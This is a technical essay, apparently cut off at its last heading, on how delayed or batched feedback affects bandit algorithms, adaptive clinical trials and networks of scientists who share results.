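A doctor cannot judge a treatment from one patient, so clinical trials treat patients in groups and use the results from one group to plan the next. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) models this with a doctor who has two treatments and must treat T patients in a small number of rounds. She gives each treatment to half the patients in a round until one looks clearly better, then gives that one to all later patients. If neither looks clearly better before the last round, she gives everyone in that round the treatment with the better average so far, because there are no later patients to benefit from what she learns.

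The main difficulty is choosing the size of the first round. Suppose T patients are treated in two rounds, with t patients in the first. If one treatment is much worse than the other, half of the first round still receives it, and the loss is proportional to t. If the treatments are close, a trial on t patients can't detect a gap smaller than about 1/√t, so the doctor may go on to give the worse treatment to nearly everyone else, for a loss of about T/√t. A larger first round increases the first loss and reduces the second. The worst-case loss is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when t is about T^(2/3).

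With a million patients, that means a first round of about 10,000 and a worst-case regret of the same order. (These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparison.) If the doctor could see every result before treating the next patient, the worst-case regret would be about √T, or 1,000. For M rounds, Perchet and colleagues found that it is about T raised to the power

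1 / (2 − 2^(1−M))

and that the first round should be about as large as the regret itself.

| Feedback rounds | Worst-case regret and size of first round, for a million patients |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| After every patient (regret only) | 1,000 |

Most of the benefit of feedback comes from the first few rounds. The number of rounds needed to come close to continuous feedback grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of T, the number of patients. Perchet and colleagues' formula gives about four rounds for a million patients and still less than five for a billion.

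The rounds have to be the right size, though. Trials often use groups of equal size, and five equal rounds would put 200,000 of the million patients in the first, half of them on the worse treatment. In Perchet and colleagues' plan, the rounds start small and grow quickly. In their simulations with between 10,000 and 40,000 patients and payoffs that followed a bell curve, five rounds of this plan gave lower regret than about 50 rounds of UCB2, a standard bandit algorithm. They calculated that a study whose outcome takes six months to measure would take a year and a half with their plan and could take 28 years with UCB2.

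Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the theory to any number of methods. Their policy starts with every method, tries each equally often in a round, and then drops those that have done clearly worse than the leader. Diversity is therefore greatest at the start and shrinks as evidence comes in. They proved that about log log T rounds are sufficient and necessary for nearly the best worst-case regret. In simulations with three methods and 50,000 trials, four rounds performed almost as well as continuous feedback. They also proved that choosing each round's length based on earlier results is essentially no better than fixing a good timetable in advance.

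Keeping the worst case small is a fairly lenient standard. When one method is far better than the rest, a researcher with continuous feedback finds out very early, while a researcher limited to a few rounds loses much more. Matching continuous feedback in both easy and hard cases takes on the order of log T rounds for T trials, or about 14 rounds for a million trials. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that adding rounds beyond a constant multiple of log T reduces regret by at most a constant factor. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that one or two rounds, whatever their size, can never achieve the lowest possible long-run regret.

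A delay therefore does limited harm as long as three or four rounds fit before the deadline and the researcher can run as many trials in each as she needs. With the eight methods, for example, cutting the rounds from eight to three raises the average number of trials needed from 4.2 to 4.9, while cutting them from two to one raises it from 5.6 to 8.

The first round has to be small in these results because the loss to every patient in the trial counts, but the first round can be larger in best-arm identification.

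### A trial that recruits while results are pending

Some real trials enrol patients continuously rather than in separate rounds. A hospital may enrol patients every week and, once the first results arrive, use them to decide whether to enrol more. *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2017) works out the best way to run such a trial when every result takes the same fixed time to arrive. The trial compares a new treatment with the standard one. It enrols patients in pairs, one for each treatment, at a fixed cost per pair. At the end, a health service chooses a treatment for a large number of future patients.

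A full trial has three stages. In the first, the hospital enrols patients but has no results yet. In the second, it enrols new patients while results from earlier ones come in. In the third, it has stopped enrolling and waits for the remaining results before the health service decides. Once enrolment stops it cannot restart, whereas Eick's doctor could pause the new treatment and return to it.

The best plan depends on how much better or worse the new treatment seems at the start. Chick and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital that can enrol 1,000 pairs of patients a year, up to 2,000 in total, and waits a year for each result. If the new treatment already looks much better or much worse than the standard one, the best plan is not to run a trial. If the two look about equal, the hospital should run a sequential trial, continuing enrolment into the second stage and stopping when the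 evidence is strong enough.

In the range between these cases, the best plan is a fixed trial. The hospital chooses a number of pairs below 1,000, enrols them all before the first result arrives, and then waits. The question is open enough to justify enrolling some pairs, but not the full 1,000 it would take to get a result while still enrolling. If results were immediate, this range would not exist, because the hospital could always look at one result before deciding whether to enrol the next pair.

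Chick and colleagues then halved the rate of enrolment. Each result still took a year, but the delay measured in pairs fell from 1,000 to 500. The range of beliefs that favoured a fixed trial disappeared, so every trial worth starting was now worth running sequentially. The range that justified any trial stayed about the same.

They also applied the model to a real trial of stents, small tubes that hold a narrowed artery open. The trial compared drug-releasing stents with plain metal ones in 1,058 patients and followed each for a year. Enrolment took about seven months, so it ended before any one-year results came in. At that pace a hospital would enrol 907 pairs of patients in a year, so a longer trial would always have 907 pairs awaiting results.

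Chick and colleagues assumed that the choice would affect two million future patients. If the two stents seemed about equally good at the start, a sequential trial was worth about $20 million more than a trial of the actual size, and about $10 million more than a fixed trial of the best size. In at most 3% of simulated trials, the results still pending when enrolment stopped reversed the choice that the earlier results supported.

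A trial of two hip operations also measured its outcome after a year, but it enrolled only about 23 pairs a year. For that trial, the sequential design was worth about £6 million more than either fixed design across 135,000 future patients, or roughly £44 per patient, compared with $5 to $10 for the stents. The two cases also differ in cost per pair and in how much patients' outcomes vary, so the number of pending results does not explain the whole gap.

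The stent model allows a cleaner comparison, because Chick and colleagues could change the rate of enrolment while keeping everything else the same. When they reduced enrolment from 907 pairs a year to 680 and then to 453, the advantage of the sequential design over the best fixed one grew, because the hospital had committed fewer patients by the time it saw its first result. But the total value of the sequential trial fell, because the hospital collected less evidence each year. Slowing enrolment to leave fewer results pending would therefore have been a mistake.

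## Choosing methods while results are still pending

Many decision makers cannot wait for results. Patients keep arriving at a hospital and visitors keep opening a website, so somebody has to pick a method for each of them while earlier results are pending. Bandit theorists have studied several rules for making these choices, and the rules differ greatly in how many methods they keep testing during the wait.

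### Repeating the favourite or spreading the trials

One popular family of rules is called upper confidence bounds, or UCB. The researcher calculates an optimistic estimate for each method and uses the method with the highest one. In a standard version, UCB1, the estimate is

average result so far + √(2 ln t / s)

where t is the number of the current trial and s is the number of results for that method. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for a method with few results, so a neglected method eventually gets another trial. When results are late, Joulani and colleagues use the same formula but count only the results that have arrived.

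Suppose a laboratory has 50 results for method A, with an average of 0.6, and 40 for method B, with an average of 0.5. At trial 91 the estimates are 1.02 for A and 0.97 for B, so the laboratory uses A. Until another result arrives, both averages and both values of s stay the same, and only ln t changes. Its growth favours B, which has fewer results, but is so slow that B would not overtake A until about trial 62 million. If the next results are 1,000 trials away, the laboratory uses A for all 1,000.

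Joulani and colleagues also describe a way to adapt any bandit algorithm designed for immediate results to delayed ones. The researcher keeps a separate queue of results for each method and feeds them to the algorithm one at a time, as if each had just come in. When the algorithm picks a method whose queue is empty, she keeps using that method until one of its results arrives, so during a long wait she tests only that method.

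Thompson sampling, a rule that dates from 1933, instead chooses each method with the probability that it is the best one, as Chapelle and Li (2011) describe it in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*. The researcher draws one plausible value for each method at random from her current beliefs and uses the method with the highest draw. If the payoffs in the example are successes and failures, and she began by thinking every success rate equally likely, the probability that A is the better method is about 83%. Her beliefs don't change while she waits for results, but the draws do, so she will split the next 1,000 trials without planning to, using A for about 830 and B for about 170.

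When the results come in, she learns about both methods. The standard error of her estimate for B falls from about 0.08 to 0.035, whereas under UCB it would not have changed. The split of trials also depends on how unsure she is about which method is better. If A were 99% likely to be better, B would get only about ten of the 1,000 trials.

Chapelle and Li tested both rules in a simulation modelled on news recommendation. At each step a program chose one of ten items to show. About once every 1,000 steps, a new item of unknown quality replaced one of the ten. Results arrived in batches, and Chapelle and Li varied the number of steps between batches. The table gives the average regret over a million steps.

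| Steps between batches | Regret with UCB | Regret with Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 25,662 | 9,049 | 2.84 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

A ten-step delay made almost no difference to UCB or Thompson sampling. With a 1,000-step delay, UCB's regret was more than nine times as high as with immediate results, and Thompson sampling's was six and a half times as high. Chapelle and Li attribute the difference to UCB being deterministic, so it repeats a bad choice until the next batch of results, while Thompson sampling randomizes. They found a similar pattern in data from the Yahoo front page, where UCB did well when results came in every ten minutes but worse at longer delays.

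Thompson sampling had most of its advantage in the simulation even without delay, with less than half the regret of UCB when results were immediate. The longest delay was also about as long as the time between replacements, so many results came too late to be much use under any rule.

UCB keeps choosing the same method because its formula ignores pending trials. A researcher could spread her trials without randomness by counting pending trials in s as well as finished ones, while leaving the averages unchanged until the results arrive. In the example with A and B, the bonus for A would then shrink with every new trial of A, and she would turn to B after 14 trials instead of 62 million.

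The best possible policy is hard to compute because it has to take pending trials into account. Guha, Munagala and Pál (2010), in *Multi-Armed Bandit Problems with Delayed Feedback*, point out that a full description of even one method must include which of its recent trials are still pending. With a delay of 20 steps, there are about a million possible patterns of pending trials for each method. Without delays, a researcher can do nearly as well as possible by taking up the methods one after another, but with delays she has to interleave them. Guha and colleagues found efficiently computable policies that guarantee a fixed fraction of the best achievable payoff, provided the delay is short compared with the total time.

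### The cost of delay when payoffs are stable

How much a delay can cost depends on whether each method's average payoff stays the same. If it does, Joulani and colleagues proved that each inferior method adds at most the following to the expected regret of UCB1:

8 ln T / gap + 3.5 × gap + gap × G

Here T is the total number of trials, the gap is the difference in average payoff between this method and the best one, and G is the expected maximum number of results for this method that are pending at once. The first two terms would be present even without a delay. The last term comes from the delay and depends on the number of pending results, not on T. With a gap of 0.1 and at most 1,000 results pending, the delay adds at most 100 to the regret, whether the researcher runs ten thousand trials or ten million.

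The extra loss is limited because the researcher incurs it only once. By the time she has enough results to drop a method, she may have started up to G more trials of it. She loses the gap on each of those trials, but then stops using the method.

These losses add up when there are many methods. If nine of ten methods fall short of the best by 0.1, and each can have 1,000 results pending, the total loss from delay can be as high as 900 under the formula. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) reduced this part of the bound by a factor of about the number of methods. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is now the number of pending results times the average gap, which is 90 in this example.

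No rule can do much better. During the first 1,000 trials the researcher has no results, so if she has no other reason to prefer one method, she loses 0.09 per trial on average whatever she does. She could give all 1,000 trials to one method picked at random, or 100 to each of the ten. Her expected loss during the wait is 90 either way, but splitting the trials eventually gives her results on all ten methods instead of one.

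The bounds cannot settle how much early diversity is best. They set an upper limit on the loss that a delay can cause, and rules that spread trials very differently can have the same limit. They also count every payoff along the way, which best-arm identification does not. Finally, they assume that the researcher must run a trial at every step, so she cannot wait for results before spending more money.

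In the results so far, a trial of one method gives no information about any other. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) covers methods that share measurable features, so that a trial of one helps to predict the payoffs of the others. Chemical compounds with common building blocks would be an example. If the waiting time does not depend on the result, the delay again adds a one-off loss, which does not grow with the number of features.

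Their algorithm does not need every result. If half the results for each method arrive within 100 steps, the delay adds a loss on the order of 100, however late the other half are. The ordinary loss from trying worse methods while learning also rises by about 40%, because the algorithm works with half the evidence. But this depends on the early results being representative. In a survival study, deaths are recorded before survivals, so the early results make a treatment look worse than it is. When waiting times depend on results in this way, the loss from the delay can grow with the square root of the number of features.

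Delay also limits how small a method's share of the trials can usefully be. The algorithm works in phases, and a phase can't end until enough results have come in for every method chosen for testing, so a method that gets very few trials can hold up the whole phase. Schlisselberg and colleagues therefore raise the smallest shares to a set minimum, which makes the estimates only slightly less accurate.

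Researchers tested Thompson sampling under delay well before anyone proved guarantees for that setting. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) proves a bound for one version of the rule. The delay adds a one-off amount to this bound, as it does for UCB, but the bound also includes a term that can grow with the total time. This term allows for random draws that underrate the best method while its results are still missing.

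### When payoffs can change

A method that works well now may work badly later. To get guarantees that hold even then, bandit theorists imagine an adversary who sets every payoff in advance, in any pattern at all. The regret is then measured against the single method that would have been best over the whole period. As part of a study of learners who share results over a network, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Mansour (2019), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, showed that the lowest worst-case regret anyone can guarantee is about

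√((K + d) × T)

where K is the number of methods and d is the delay in steps. (As with the batched trials, the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.)

With ten methods and 10,000 trials, the formula gives about 316 if results are immediate, 3,178 if they are 1,000 steps late, and slightly more than 10,000 if they are 10,000 steps late. The last figure guarantees nothing, because payoffs here lie between 0 and 1 and nobody could lose more than 10,000. An earlier approach, which Joulani and colleagues extended to varying delays, runs d + 1 copies of an ordinary algorithm in rotation so that each copy sees its last result before it chooses again. Its bound is √((d + 1) × K × T), which already exceeds 10,000 at a delay of 1,000.

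To see why the delay does so much more harm here, suppose that the adversary changes the payoffs at random every 1,000 steps and keeps them constant in between. With a delay of 1,000, the results from each block arrive only after the block is over. The researcher's 10,000 trials then amount to ten decisions, each with 1,000 times the stakes. When d is much larger than K, the worst-case loss per trial is about √(d/T), or one over the square root of the number of feedback rounds. That is 0.32 with ten rounds and 0.10 with a hundred. Three or four well-chosen rounds are nearly enough when payoffs are stable, but they give very little protection when payoffs can change in any way.

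If waiting times vary, the total delay over all trials, D, replaces d × T in the bound. Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, proved this bound and showed that ignoring very late results can lower it. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 trials take 5,000 steps each and the rest take ten. With all results included, √(KT + D) is about 836. Ignoring the 100 slowest adds at most 100 but reduces the square root to about 446, for a total of 546.

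A researcher seldom knows in advance whether payoffs will stay stable. The 2025 algorithm by Schlisselberg and colleagues comes close to the best possible guarantee in both cases. It drops inferior methods step by step, as Gao and colleagues' policy does, but keeps testing them at a lower rate, because otherwise the researcher would never find out that one of them had improved. Each time enough new trials confirm that a dropped method is worse, the algorithm halves its testing rate. If the method does much better than before it was dropped, the rate doubles. After enough of these improvements, the algorithm stops relying on stable payoffs and switches to a rule designed for an adversary. The possibility of change is thus a clear reason to keep several methods in use, but it would apply even if results were immediate.

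### Clinical trials with late responses

Worst-case bounds are a poor guide to what happens in a typical trial with a hundred patients. Hardwick, Oehmke and Stout (2006), in *New Adaptive Designs for Delayed Response Models*, calculated this exactly for two treatments with unknown success rates, where every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely at the start. Patients arrived at random times, and their responses appeared after random delays. They compared the best policy, which takes all the pending responses into account, with a popular rule called randomized play-the-winner. Under this rule, a doctor chooses the treatment by drawing a ball from an urn. Each success adds a ball for the same treatment, and each failure adds one for the other.

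| Average wait, in patient arrivals | Expected successes, best policy | Expected successes, play-the-winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 57.9 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 57.3 |
| 100 | 61.5 | 55.7 |
| 1,000 | 55.8 | 52.6 |

A doctor who learned nothing during the trial would expect 50 successes. If the average wait for a response is as long as the whole trial, the doctor has only about 37% of the earlier responses when the last patient arrives, but the best policy still keeps 77% of the possible gain. Even with this delay, the best policy does better than play-the-winner with immediate responses, so in this trial the choice of rule matters more than a delay of 100 patients.

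Hardwick and colleagues also tried a simpler rule. For each new patient, the doctor imagines giving one treatment or the other, waiting for that response and all the pending ones, and then giving everyone else whichever treatment looks better. She picks the treatment for which this plan has the higher expected value. If one treatment has many responses pending and the other has none, she tends to choose the one with none. The rule doesn't use the length of the delay, but it came within about 0.2 successes of the best policy when both treatments had the same average delay.

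They also looked at treatments with very different delays. If one treatment's responses came after about one arrival and the other's almost never came during the trial, the best policy still produced 61.3 successes. The doctor can learn whether the fast treatment is better or worse than she expects the slow one to be, which is often enough to choose well. But she learns almost nothing about the slow treatment, however often she uses it.

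Williamson, Jacko and Jaki (2022), in *Generalisations of a Bayesian decision-theoretic randomisation procedure*, simulated trials of 75 patients with a fixed delay before each response. In one case, the treatments had success rates of 50% and 10%. Their rule planned ahead to maximize successes, but partly randomized each assignment and tried to give each treatment to at least about 12 patients. With immediate responses, 83% of patients received the better treatment. This fell to 73% when responses came 25 patients late and to about 60% at 50 patients late. At a delay of 75, the doctor saw no response until she had treated everyone, and the rule did no better than an equal split.

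The trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real difference between the treatments, rose with the delay. Until the first response came in, the rule assigned patients to the two treatments with equal probability, so a longer delay gave a more balanced comparison. The effect was strongest for a version of the rule that aimed only to maximize successes. With a delay of five patients, that version gave 91% of patients the better treatment but had a power of only about 50%. The delay increased early diversity, which was worse for the patients in the trial but better for anyone who later relied on its conclusions.

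The rule produced this diversity because the doctor began with the same beliefs about both treatments. If she had begun with even a slight preference, the rule could have favoured the same treatment throughout the wait, with only its built-in randomness adding variety. A delay therefore leads to a balanced trial only if the starting beliefs or the rule itself is balanced.

Random delays did less harm than fixed ones, because some responses came early. Even when the average delay was 100 patients, longer than the whole trial, about 67% of patients received the better treatment.

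### Early signals of the final result

A researcher may also get early information about a trial long before its final result. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, give as examples a health check-up during treatment, a click that may lead to a purchase, and the first reviews of a paper that a journal may later accept. In their model, the researcher sees one of S possible signals immediately after each trial and the payoff d steps later. The payoff depends only on the signal, so once two methods have produced the same signal, their expected payoffs are the same.

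If the link between signals and payoffs is stable, the lowest worst-case regret falls from about √((K + d) × T) to about

√((K + min(S, d)) × T)

The signals help only if they take fewer distinct values than the delay has steps. With ten methods, a million trials and a delay of 100 steps, a signal with five possible values reduces the bound from about 10,500 to 3,900. A signal with 200 possible values does not reduce it, because the researcher would take too long to learn what each value means.

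Esposito and colleagues' algorithm shows how the gain arises. With a fixed delay of d steps, the researcher waits for final payoffs as usual until she has d of them for a signal. From then on, whenever that signal appears, she uses a slightly optimistic estimate of its average payoff as if it were the result. The estimate includes payoffs from every method that produced the signal, so trials of one method help her judge another.

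Signals can still help when the methods change, as long as what the signals mean stays the same. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) gives the example of an online bookshop, where a book's popularity rises and falls but the chance that someone who downloads it will read it does not change. Esposito and colleagues proved that signals do not improve the worst-case guarantee if an adversary can change what the signals mean.

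*Impatient Bandits* (2025) uses a form of Thompson sampling to study trials that reveal information gradually before the final payoff. The bound on regret falls as the early outcomes reveal more about the final one. If they reveal nothing, the bound is the same as for ordinary delayed results.

A researcher who has not yet seen any final payoffs can use early signals only if she already has some idea of what they mean. Esposito and colleagues' algorithm gains nothing from the signals before the first payoffs arrive, so it doesn't help if the deadline comes first. Thompson sampling can use the signals sooner because it starts from a prior belief, but a wrong belief can lead the researcher to the wrong method. She also needs the signal to mean the same thing for every method. This condition fails for a drug that lowers prostate-specific antigen without slowing the cancer. Good results from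 other drugs that lowered the protein would make such a drug look better than it is.

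## Delay in networks of researchers who share results

In the models discussed so far, a single decision maker chooses every trial, and late results usually make her choices worse. When researchers in a community each choose their own trials, however, slow communication can improve the final answer. Researchers who have not yet heard about a discouraging result keep working on the method that produced it, and their work may show that the result was bad luck.

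### Slower news and better answers

In Zollman's simulations, each scientist uses whichever of two treatments looks better and learns from her own results and those of her neighbours. Suppose there are ten scientists, the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one 50.1%, and each scientist treats 1,000 patients per round. If everyone sees everyone's results, the community settles on the better treatment about 89% of the time. If the scientists form a ring and each sees only her own results and those of two neighbours, the community does so about 97% of the time.

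The problem is very hard because the new treatment cures on average only one more patient in 1,000 than the old one, while chance typically moves the number cured by about 16 in either direction. A bad round is therefore almost as likely as a good one. In the complete network, all ten scientists see a bad round at once, and if it lowers everyone's credence that the new treatment is better to below one half, nobody uses that treatment again. In the ring, only the scientist who had the bad round and her two neighbours see it, and the others go on collecting data.

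Zollman measured the difference in groups of six. After disappointing results from the new treatment, about four times as many scientists changed treatment in the complete network as in the most reliable network. When only one scientist was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. The best predictor of success was the network's density, the share of possible links that exist. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group.

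However, the ring took far more rounds than the complete network to reach the right answer. When the old treatment is the better one, every network eventually reaches the right answer, so a sparse network only slows the community down.

A sparse network works much like a communication lag. In a ring of ten scientists, the one opposite a scientist who gets favorable results with the new treatment is five links away, so those results take at least five rounds to influence her. Unlike with a true lag, she never sees the original results.

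A true lag can protect a method too, as Zollman's four medical researchers show. Two of them tried the new treatment and got discouraging results, and after they shared them, nobody would use the treatment again. Suppose instead that each hears the other's result one round late. The more optimistic of the two, who knows only of her own bad result, still puts the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.56, so she runs a second experiment. If the treatment is better, that experiment has a 60% chance of going well. If it does go well, it cancels out her colleague's bad result, which arrives at the same time, and she carries on at 0.56. A lag of one round therefore gives the better treatment a 60% chance of surviving at a point where it would otherwise certainly have been abandoned.

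### Where the advantage disappears

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the simulations with larger differences between the treatments, larger groups and different amounts of data per round. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times. The table shows how much more often groups in a ring found the better treatment than groups in a complete network when each scientist had 1,000 patients per round.

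| Scientists | Cure rate of the new treatment | Advantage of the ring, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | about 8 |
| 10 | 51% | less than 2 |
| 10 | 52.5% or more | none |
| 100 | 50.1% | 0.9 |

With 100 scientists, even the complete network succeeded in 99.1% of runs, because together they collect so much data that luck seldom misleads them. The complete network took an average of 20 rounds to agree, while the ring took 1,977. If a round lasted a week, the complete network would take 20 weeks and the ring 38 years, and the ring's success rate would be less than one percentage point higher. A community with a deadline ten years away would do much better with the complete network.

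The ring's advantage is also larger when each scientist treats fewer patients before she reconsiders. She needs about the same total amount of data to make up her mind whatever the size of the rounds, but with smaller rounds she decides more often and so has more chances to act on a short run of bad luck.

Restricting communication therefore helps only when evidence is scarce, and it seems strange to withhold evidence then. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies that let everyone use all the data. Some scientists could keep testing a method that looks worse, or the community could require a minimum amount of evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a method. This requirement works like a larger round because scientists gather more data between decisions.

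They never saw the effect reverse in this model, so a sparse network may always be slightly more reliable. But nobody knows which real communities resemble the few settings where the difference matters.

In other models, too, a group can abandon a good method too soon. Angere and Olsson (2016) found that dense networks generally hurt performance in their simulation of Bayesian inquirers. In *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), people face the same bandit problem one after another. Each person sees the earlier outcomes and picks the option that looks best for herself, but the group can still fail to learn which option is best.

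### Slow sharing and slow switching

In Zollman's model, the scientists choose between two known treatments. Researchers who design something new usually have far more options, many of them variations on each other. Pérez Velilla, Werling and Smaldino (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, review several kinds of model for such problems. They argue that anything that prolongs transient diversity improves the solution a group finally agrees on but slows agreement.

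One of these models, the NK landscape, comes from the study of genes. A solution consists of N elements, each of which is present or absent, so 20 elements give about a million possible solutions. K is the number of other elements that affect the value of each one. If K is zero, a researcher can change one element at a time, keep every change that helps, and always reach the best solution. If K is larger, she may get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that changing any one element would make worse, even though a quite different combination would be better.

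Lazer and Friedman used this model in 2007 to study groups whose members search on their own and also copy better solutions from their neighbours. On simple problems, dense networks did best, because the first person to find a good solution could pass it on at once. Sparse networks did better on complex problems, because when everyone quickly copies the best solution so far, they all work on improving the same design and leave the rest of the landscape unexplored. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which short paths between members speed up exploitation and longer paths preserve the diversity that exploration needs.

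People can also learn from each other more slowly without any change to the network. In March's 1991 model of a firm, employees gradually adopt the firm's beliefs, and the firm learns from its employees. Pérez Velilla and colleagues report that firms ended up with more accurate beliefs when employees adopted the firm's beliefs slowly, though agreement took longer. In other models they review, small groups work separately and meet only occasionally, so each has time to develop a different solution that the others can later combine with their own.

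Slow switching has a similar effect, even when researchers hear every result immediately. If they adopt a colleague's method only when it looks substantially better than their own, they show what Pérez Velilla and colleagues call behavioural inertia. This inertia improved final solutions in both landscape models and networks of bandit learners. Researchers also have a practical reason to switch slowly, because retraining staff and buying new equipment may cost more than a slightly better method is worth.

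Several studies in the review found that efficient networks do better than sparse ones when something other than sparse communication maintains diversity. A community whose members are slow to switch may therefore gain little from hearing results late.

Inertia also makes agents slower to recognize that the evidence has changed. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a dispute from eighteenth-century chemistry. According to one theory, burning releases a substance called phlogiston, so a burnt solid should lose mass. According to the other, burning takes up oxygen, so the solid should gain mass. In one simulation, sixteen agents saw mass losses for 80 rounds and then saw gains. They switched to the oxygen theory only after the new observations had outweighed all the support built up by the old ones.

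In another of their experiments, diversity lasted for no good reason. Half the agents could measure only how much gas a burning solid takes up, which both theories predict equally well, and the other half measured the change in mass. When agents shared only what they expected to observe under each theory, the gas group went on favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. The gas group's dissent gave the community no useful information, because its measurements could not distinguish the two theories.

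Experiments with people give mixed support for slower sharing. In 2008, Mason and colleagues found that fully connected groups did best on problems with one good solution, while partly connected groups did better on problems with several local optima. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, participants combined ingredients into medicines and could use successful medicines as ingredients in later ones. More than half of the partly connected groups got past the limits set by their early discoveries, but none of the fully connected groups did.

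A larger study by Mason and Watts in 2012 found the opposite, with fully connected groups doing best even on complex problems. Pérez Velilla and colleagues point out that these participants kept trying different solutions although they could see everyone else's. Participants in a later experiment also avoided repeating what their neighbours were doing. When people try different solutions of their own accord, a group doesn't need a sparse network to stay diverse.

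*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) reports experiments with groups of AI agents in which fully connected and hierarchical groups again had the largest gains in accuracy, while sparse groups and rings improved more gradually. All the groups became less diverse as their agents interacted.

### Agents who explore anyway

For agents who explore on purpose, late messages can be purely a cost. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues studied a network in which N agents face the same bandit problem with K methods, and each agent forwards the results it hears. A result takes one round to cross each link, and agents discard it after d links. Over T rounds, the average regret per agent is at most about

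√((d + 1 + A × K/N) × T)

where A is the largest number of agents who can be chosen so that no two are within d links of each other. (As before, the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.) The d in the formula is the cost of waiting for messages, and K/N reflects the benefit of dividing the exploration among more agents.

In an example with ten agents, 20 methods and 10,000 rounds, sharing results late is much better than not sharing them, and sharing quickly is better still. An agent working alone has a worst-case regret of about 447. In a ring whose messages travel up to five links, every agent eventually hears from every other, so A is one, and the regret per agent falls to about 283. In a complete network, where all messages arrive after one round, it is about 200.

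This result differs from Zollman's because the agents choose methods differently. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' agents pick methods at random, with higher probabilities for those that have done well, so a method with poor results still gets an occasional trial. A run of bad luck cannot make the whole community abandon a method permanently, so there is no benefit in withholding poor results from any agent.

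A model that Kummerfeld and Zollman published in 2016 connects the two cases. Each of eight agents usually picks the method with the best average so far, but with a fixed probability tries the other one. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran it, agents who explored 5% of the time earned more in a ring, while agents who explored 35% of the time earned more in a complete network. Both differences shrank when the better method was easier to recognize. Slow communication thus helps mainly as a substitute for exploration that nobody undertakes on purpose. (Researchers may also hold back on purpose in order to learn from others, which neither group of agents does.)

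### What changes when the results themselves are late

All of these models delay or restrict news about results that already exist. Network epistemology does not seem to have a published model with an explicit outcome lag. Even in the 2026 model by Hallgren and colleagues, where information takes a round to pass from one agent to another, every agent makes a new observation at the start of each round. The rest of this part is therefore reasoning from the basic model about the effect of an outcome lag, without simulations to support it.

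In the earlier example, the doctor's old treatment cures 50% of patients. She thinks the new one is equally likely to cure 60% or 40%, and the true rate is 60%. She uses the new treatment as long as it looks at least as good as the old one. Each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by two thirds, so she stops using it as soon as failures outnumber successes.

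If results are immediate, quitting is final. Let Q be the probability that failures ever get ahead. With probability 0.4, this happens with the first patient. With probability 0.6 the first patient recovers, and failures then have to gain two places, which has probability Q × Q. So

Q = 0.4 + 0.6 Q²

and the solution that applies here is Q = 2/3. She abandons the better treatment two times out of three.

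Now suppose each result arrives ten patients late. When the doctor first quits, ten more patients have already had the new treatment and their results are pending. Failures are ahead by one, so once successes lead by one among the pending results, her belief returns to even and she goes back to the new treatment. This happens in 88% of cases: 60% with the first pending result, another 14% with the third, and the rest by the ninth.

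She may quit again later, possibly with fewer results pending. The chance that she permanently abandons the better treatment depends on how many are pending then, but it is between 19% and 25%, compared with 67% when results are immediate.

The lag that provides this protection does harm if the new treatment is the bad kind. With immediate results, failures outnumber successes after five patients on average. With the lag, at least fifteen patients will have received the treatment by then, and the doctor may give it to still more if the late results look promising.

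She could get the same protection without a lag by giving the new treatment to up to ten more patients whenever it falls behind, and dropping it only if it has not caught up by then. With this rule she loses the better treatment in 19% of cases. If the treatment is the bad kind, about 25 patients receive it on average instead of five, which raises the expected loss by two cures. The rule is worth following if at least about 40 patients are still to come. An outcome lag forces similar persistence on a doctor who would not have chosen it, and also makes her wait for the results.

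When researchers share results, each one's pending results can change what the others do. Suppose Zollman's four researchers share everything at once, but each experiment takes an extra round to produce its result. By the time the two discouraging results arrive, both researchers working on the new treatment have started second experiments. There is a 36% chance that both of these go well, in which case the most optimistic researcher returns to the new treatment. If results take two extra rounds, four are pending, and the chance that she returns at some point rises to 53%. A complete network can therefore recover from early bad luck if enough results are still pending, without anyone withholding results.

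But a delay can protect only a method that somebody is already testing. If all four researchers had started at 0.49, nobody would have tried the new treatment, so a longer delay would have made no difference. In Zollman's simulations, each scientist's starting belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so all the scientists in a group of ten start below one half in only about one run in a thousand. Researchers in a real field may well share the same doubts, because they read the same papers and train with the same teachers.

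A delay also doesn't add variety while it lasts. Until the first results arrive, nobody has a reason to change their mind, so everyone repeats their first choice. If five of ten scientists started with the new treatment, the same five are still using it when the delay ends.

### Arranging variety in practice

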